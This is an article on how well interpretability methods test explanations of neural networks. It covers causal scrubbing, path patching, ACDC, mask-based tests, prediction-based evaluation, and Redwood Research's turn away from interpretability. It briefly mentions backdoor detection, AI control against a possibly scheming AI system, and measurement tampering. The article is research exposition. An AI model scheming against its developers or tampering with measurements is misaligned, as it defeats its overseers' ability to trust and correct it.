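This difference appeared in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 debate between Nanda, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, another author of the 2022 posts. One of the two Redwood researchers claimed that induction heads don't exist, if the term means heads that induction explains well. Nanda answered that the original evidence had shown only that some heads sometimes do induction, not that they do nothing else.

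They also disagreed about how high a score has to be. The Redwood side argued for about 99% in large models. On a scale that starts from mean ablation, GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4. By one rough estimate in the debate, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of its performance would perform no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that scored 90% might therefore cover only abilities that weaker models share, and miss whatever makes the stronger model dangerous. Nanda found this compelling, but suspected that the gap between the two models comes from a few crucial places rather than a small improvement everywhere. If so, an explanation of those places could be useful even with a modest average score, although the average wouldn't show whether they were covered.

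Nanda's other defence was that some of the lost performance might come from "clumsiness in our ablations" rather than a mistake in the explanation. Resampling can insert odd information or disturb heads that normally cancel each other. A Redwood researcher saw no reason to blame the ablations when the explanation might be wrong. Both problems can occur, and only follow-up experiments can distinguish them.

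### Why Redwood stopped

When Redwood published the posts at the start of December 2022, it expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of its future interpretability work. That same month, Shlegeris began to doubt that such work was worth the effort. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe what changed their minds.

Redwood had applied causal scrubbing to several explanations that its researchers believed were good, and the numbers were "pretty unimpressive". Greenblatt had also been studying how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was", in work that Redwood mostly never published. Greenblatt chose this behaviour, which accounts for a relatively large part of the loss, whereas interpretability researchers tend to choose behaviours that look easy to explain. The models used many small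 heuristics, adding up contributions from individual words and then adjusting the total for combinations of words. Greenblatt found no simple way to describe the whole.

Greenblatt concluded that a true finding about a mechanism can still mislead. An experiment may show that a mechanism affects the model's answer when dozens of others do too, and some of them matter more. Researchers who report a mechanism without saying how much of the effect it accounts for can easily give the impression that they have explained the behaviour.

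Redwood then asked which safety problems required a detailed, human-readable account of a model's internals, and usually found an easier way to solve them. One project tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). It began with complicated methods based partly on causal scrubbing, but simple baselines did better. During 2023 Redwood moved towards AI control, which develops safeguards that should work even if an AI system is scheming against its developers. Shlegeris later said Redwood should not have done interpretability at all.

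Shlegeris also wrote a retrospective under Redwood Research's main post, calling causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution that mainly produced negative results. It showed that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had described, and it gave mediocre results for indirect object identification. These results had little influence on anyone outside Redwood, but they led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later, and Shlegeris was glad it did.

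The retrospective suggests several reasons why so few people built on the work. Causal scrubbing is moderately annoying to implement. Researchers have little incentive to get it working because it makes explanations look bad, which Shlegeris thinks they are. Researchers in the field also put little effort into checking whether their explanations are faithful, and Redwood failed to persuade many people that a low score means an explanation is importantly wrong.

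Shlegeris added that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy scale, and that measures of faithfulness therefore no longer seem very important. This claim is broader than the published scores support, since they cover only a parenthesis checker, a two-layer language model and one task in GPT-2 small. Low scores show that those explanations were incomplete, but not that better ones are impossible. The broader claim depends more on experience like Greenblatt's with "is" and "was".

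Lawrence Chan agreed with much of the retrospective, including the point that low scores discourage people, but listed some successful uses on very small models. Chan had written a version of causal scrubbing by hand to check the explanation of modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability challenges set by Stephen Casper. Chan also mentioned Erik Jenner's research on abstractions as closely related and still active. The modular arithmetic result partly answers Nanda's worry about how strict the test is, since it shows that a good explanation of a trained network can pass.

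Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has since become less ambitious about the field too. He told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

### Path patching

Redwood's own simplification of causal scrubbing is path patching. The researcher lists the paths through the network that matter and makes no claim about what the nodes on them represent. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain, each run then needs only two inputs, a reference $x_r$ and a counterfactual $x_c$. In the treeified network $G_T$, which has one input for each of its $N$ paths, the patched output is

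$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x_1, \dots, x_N), \qquad x_i = \begin{cases} x_r & \text{if path } i \text{ matters} \\ x_c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs, the score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(x_r),\, G(x_c))\big]}\right) \cdot 100\%.$$

The denominator is the error when no path matters. The formula measures the difference on each pair of inputs before averaging, so differences don't cancel out. In this respect, path patching is stricter than causal scrubbing with its usual score.

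Unlike causal scrubbing, path patching doesn't test what a node represents. In the toy network, it can check whether $z_1$ matters through node A, but not whether A represents "$z_1 > 3$". The hypothesis that A detects even numbers would get the same score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that dropping the explanation of each node leaves the standard circuit discovery problem, which is to find whether a path matters for the task.

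Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 small tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. A hypothesis in which only two of its 144 attention heads matter scored 72.8%, and one with eight heads scored 98.0%. These scores show where information about N travels, but not what the heads do with it. For example, one head might pass on the size of N and another whether N is round. Causal scrubbing could test the second claim by swapping that head's activation between prompts where N is 40 and 70, but not between prompts where N is 40 and 43.

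Carefully chosen counterfactuals can recover a little of what path patching leaves out. Adding noise to the input of one head in GPT-2 small lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 83.9%, while patching in a different number left it almost unchanged at 88.3%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that this head helps the model recognise that the previous token is a number. If every counterfactual also contains a number, that information stays the same, so researchers using path patching can set this head aside and concentrate on heads that respond to the number's value.

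### Automated circuit discovery

Nanda had hoped people could use causal scrubbing to find circuits as well as to check them. A Redwood researcher replied that this was fairly easy to do by resampling each node, keeping the ones whose replacement did the most damage, and then searching upstream of those in the same way. ACDC, the circuit-finding algorithm from 2023, is a systematic version of this idea, and one of its authors has said that causal scrubbing inspired it.

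ACDC starts with the whole graph and works back from the output, one edge at a time. It replaces each edge's activation with its value on another input. If this changes a chosen measure by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. The researcher supplies a dataset, a measure and a threshold, but no hypothesis.

This makes a large difference to the amount of computation. If GPT-2 small has one node for each of its 24 layers, plus an input and an output, and every node feeds all later ones, the graph has almost 17 million paths but only

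$$\frac{26 \times 25}{2} = 325$$

edges. With a node for each head there are far more edges, and the same ACDC author described the search as slow for that reason. Methods that estimate the effect of each edge, or learn which parts to keep, now find better circuits than other approaches.

A circuit that ACDC finds still needs a separate test because small changes can add up. If the threshold is 0.01 and the search removes 500 edges, the measure could drift by almost 5. ACDC also doesn't label what each part of the circuit does. It can show that a head belongs in the circuit for indirect object identification, but a person has to work out that the head copies names.

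| | Causal scrubbing | Path patching | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | Two graphs and a correspondence | A list of important paths | A dataset, a measure and a threshold |
| Inputs combined in one run | Often many (up to 51 for the parenthesis checker) | Two | Two |
| Tests which connections matter | Yes | Yes | Searches for them |
| Tests what the nodes represent | Yes | No | No |

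### Testing many combinations of parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes another method, which is stricter than causal scrubbing in one way and looser in another. It splits a model's weights into components, estimates how important each one is on a given input, and scales each by a mask between 0 and 1. The mask must be 1 for an important component but can take any value from 0 to 1 for an unimportant one, and the output should stay the same for every permitted combination of masks.

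The earlier example of a network that computes $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$ shows what this adds. Suppose only the first term counts as important. Removing the other two together changes nothing, because they cancel. With separate masks $m_2$ and $m_3$, the output is

$$(1 + m_2 - m_3)\sin x,$$

which is right only when the two masks are equal. Setting $m_2 = 1$ and $m_3 = 0$ doubles the output and exposes the omission.

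The method can't try every combination, so it draws some masks at random and uses gradient ascent to find others that do as much damage as possible. This search resembles the adversary that Redwood proposed in 2022 but never finished, except that it chooses how much of each component to remove instead of adding structure to the hypothesis. As with path patching, passing the test doesn't show what a component represents. The work is evidence that some researchers still consider faithfulness worth pursuing, since it trains for faithfulness directly.

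### The name in recent papers

Surveys still present causal scrubbing as a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, lists it and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a causal claim. It also says that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so incomplete explanations are still normal. The method's influence is clearest in the use of resampling, which Kousar and Zia credit it with making a common alternative to mean ablation.

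Causal scrubbing is popular in surveys, but full recursive tests with published scores remain rare, and Redwood's experiments from 2022 are still the best documented. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) says that researchers have rarely applied causal scrubbing and similar tools to foundational questions, and its own study of sentiment uses activation patching. In OpenAI's recent *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the circuit for closing a quoted string in Python code has only 12 nodes and 9 edges, yet the project's circuits still fell short of the standard of causal scrubbing.

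Descriptions of the method also vary. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the original version, in which a hypothesis graph restricts which inputs can supply a replacement. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a simpler procedure that intervenes only on parts the hypothesis leaves out. This procedure is closer to path patching because it never swaps an important node between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.

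In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) apply the name "causal scrubbing" to a method even further from the original. They studied a network that turns recordings from electrodes in one person's brain into speech. The person had spoken sentences aloud, mouthed them silently or only imagined saying them. The network processes a recording from one of these modes, and the experimenters replace its activations at a chosen layer. Part of the replacement comes from a matching "donor" recording in another mode, such as the same sentence spoken aloud, and the rest comes from a different donor chosen at random. The part from the matching donor is either 16 of the 64 channels in an early layer, a quarter of the steps in a later one, or both. As a control, they take a random block of the same size from the matching donor instead.

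This is a sensible way to find out whether a small part of a layer is enough to transfer information between modes. But it involves no interpretation graph, recursion or claim about what the kept part represents. A good result supports a claim about location, and a reader who knows only the 2022 method could easily think it supports a stronger one. Anyone citing a causal scrubbing result should therefore check how the experimenters chose the replacements.

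### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

The main alternative to all these tests is Shlegeris's proposal to judge an explanation by whether it helps someone do something, such as construct inputs that fool the model. The OpenAI work on sparse models gives a good example, a circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the whole text, and compares the result with a threshold. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The researchers tried long lists, and the model failed as predicted. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

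This prediction is impressive because it concerns inputs outside the original task and the researchers derived it from the mechanism. It doesn't establish that the circuit is complete, because the attack would still work if other mechanisms also contributed to the answer. Causal scrubbing on short lists, by contrast, could reveal missing mechanisms on those lists but would provide no evidence about long ones.

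*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, uses prediction as a large-scale test. It introduced CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and investigates the cause by editing the prompt. For example, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because some parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming them should prevent the error. CHIVE runs 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour and measures how often it occurs after each edit.

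Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to evaluate interpretability tools. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult one of three tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, across two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

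The result is a reason for caution about treating a description of activations as a causal explanation. It is less relevant to circuits that researchers have already tested by intervention, which the study didn't evaluate. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, and Karvonen and colleagues note that interpretability is most useful where nobody can get the right answer just by rerunning the model. Still, the study includes a comparison with a transcript reader, which circuit research often lacks. Similarly, simple methods worked best on Redwood's own benchmark for measurement tampering.

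Predicting the effects of prompt edits can't replace a test of mechanism, because two networks can respond to every edit in the same way while using different internal steps. A good faithfulness score also doesn't guarantee practical value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish a connection between their score and any application. They suggest measuring how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps people find inputs that fool a model, which would make percentages like 72% easier to interpret.

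### When the full test repays its cost

Causal scrubbing is worth the effort when someone intends to rely on what the nodes represent. For example, a monitor that interprets an activation as "this list is nested" depends on that label being right. If the claim is only that certain heads matter, path patching tests it with far less work. If there is no hypothesis yet, a search such as ACDC is a better place to start. If the aim is a practical result that people can measure directly, such as detecting backdoors, it is better to do so and compare the method with a simple baseline.

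The test takes the least effort for tasks like parenthesis strings, modular arithmetic and the small Python tasks for sparse models, where the explanation has few important paths and a program can generate matching inputs.

A researcher can avoid much wasted effort by first running path patching on the paths marked as important in the full hypothesis. If the path patching score is already poor, labelling the nodes will rarely help, because labels only allow more swaps. If the score is good, the researcher can add one label at a time and see which ones lower it. This may take a few days for a circuit of 12 nodes. For a circuit with 26 heads and unknown MLP contributions, it makes more sense to label only the heads whose meaning someone plans to use.
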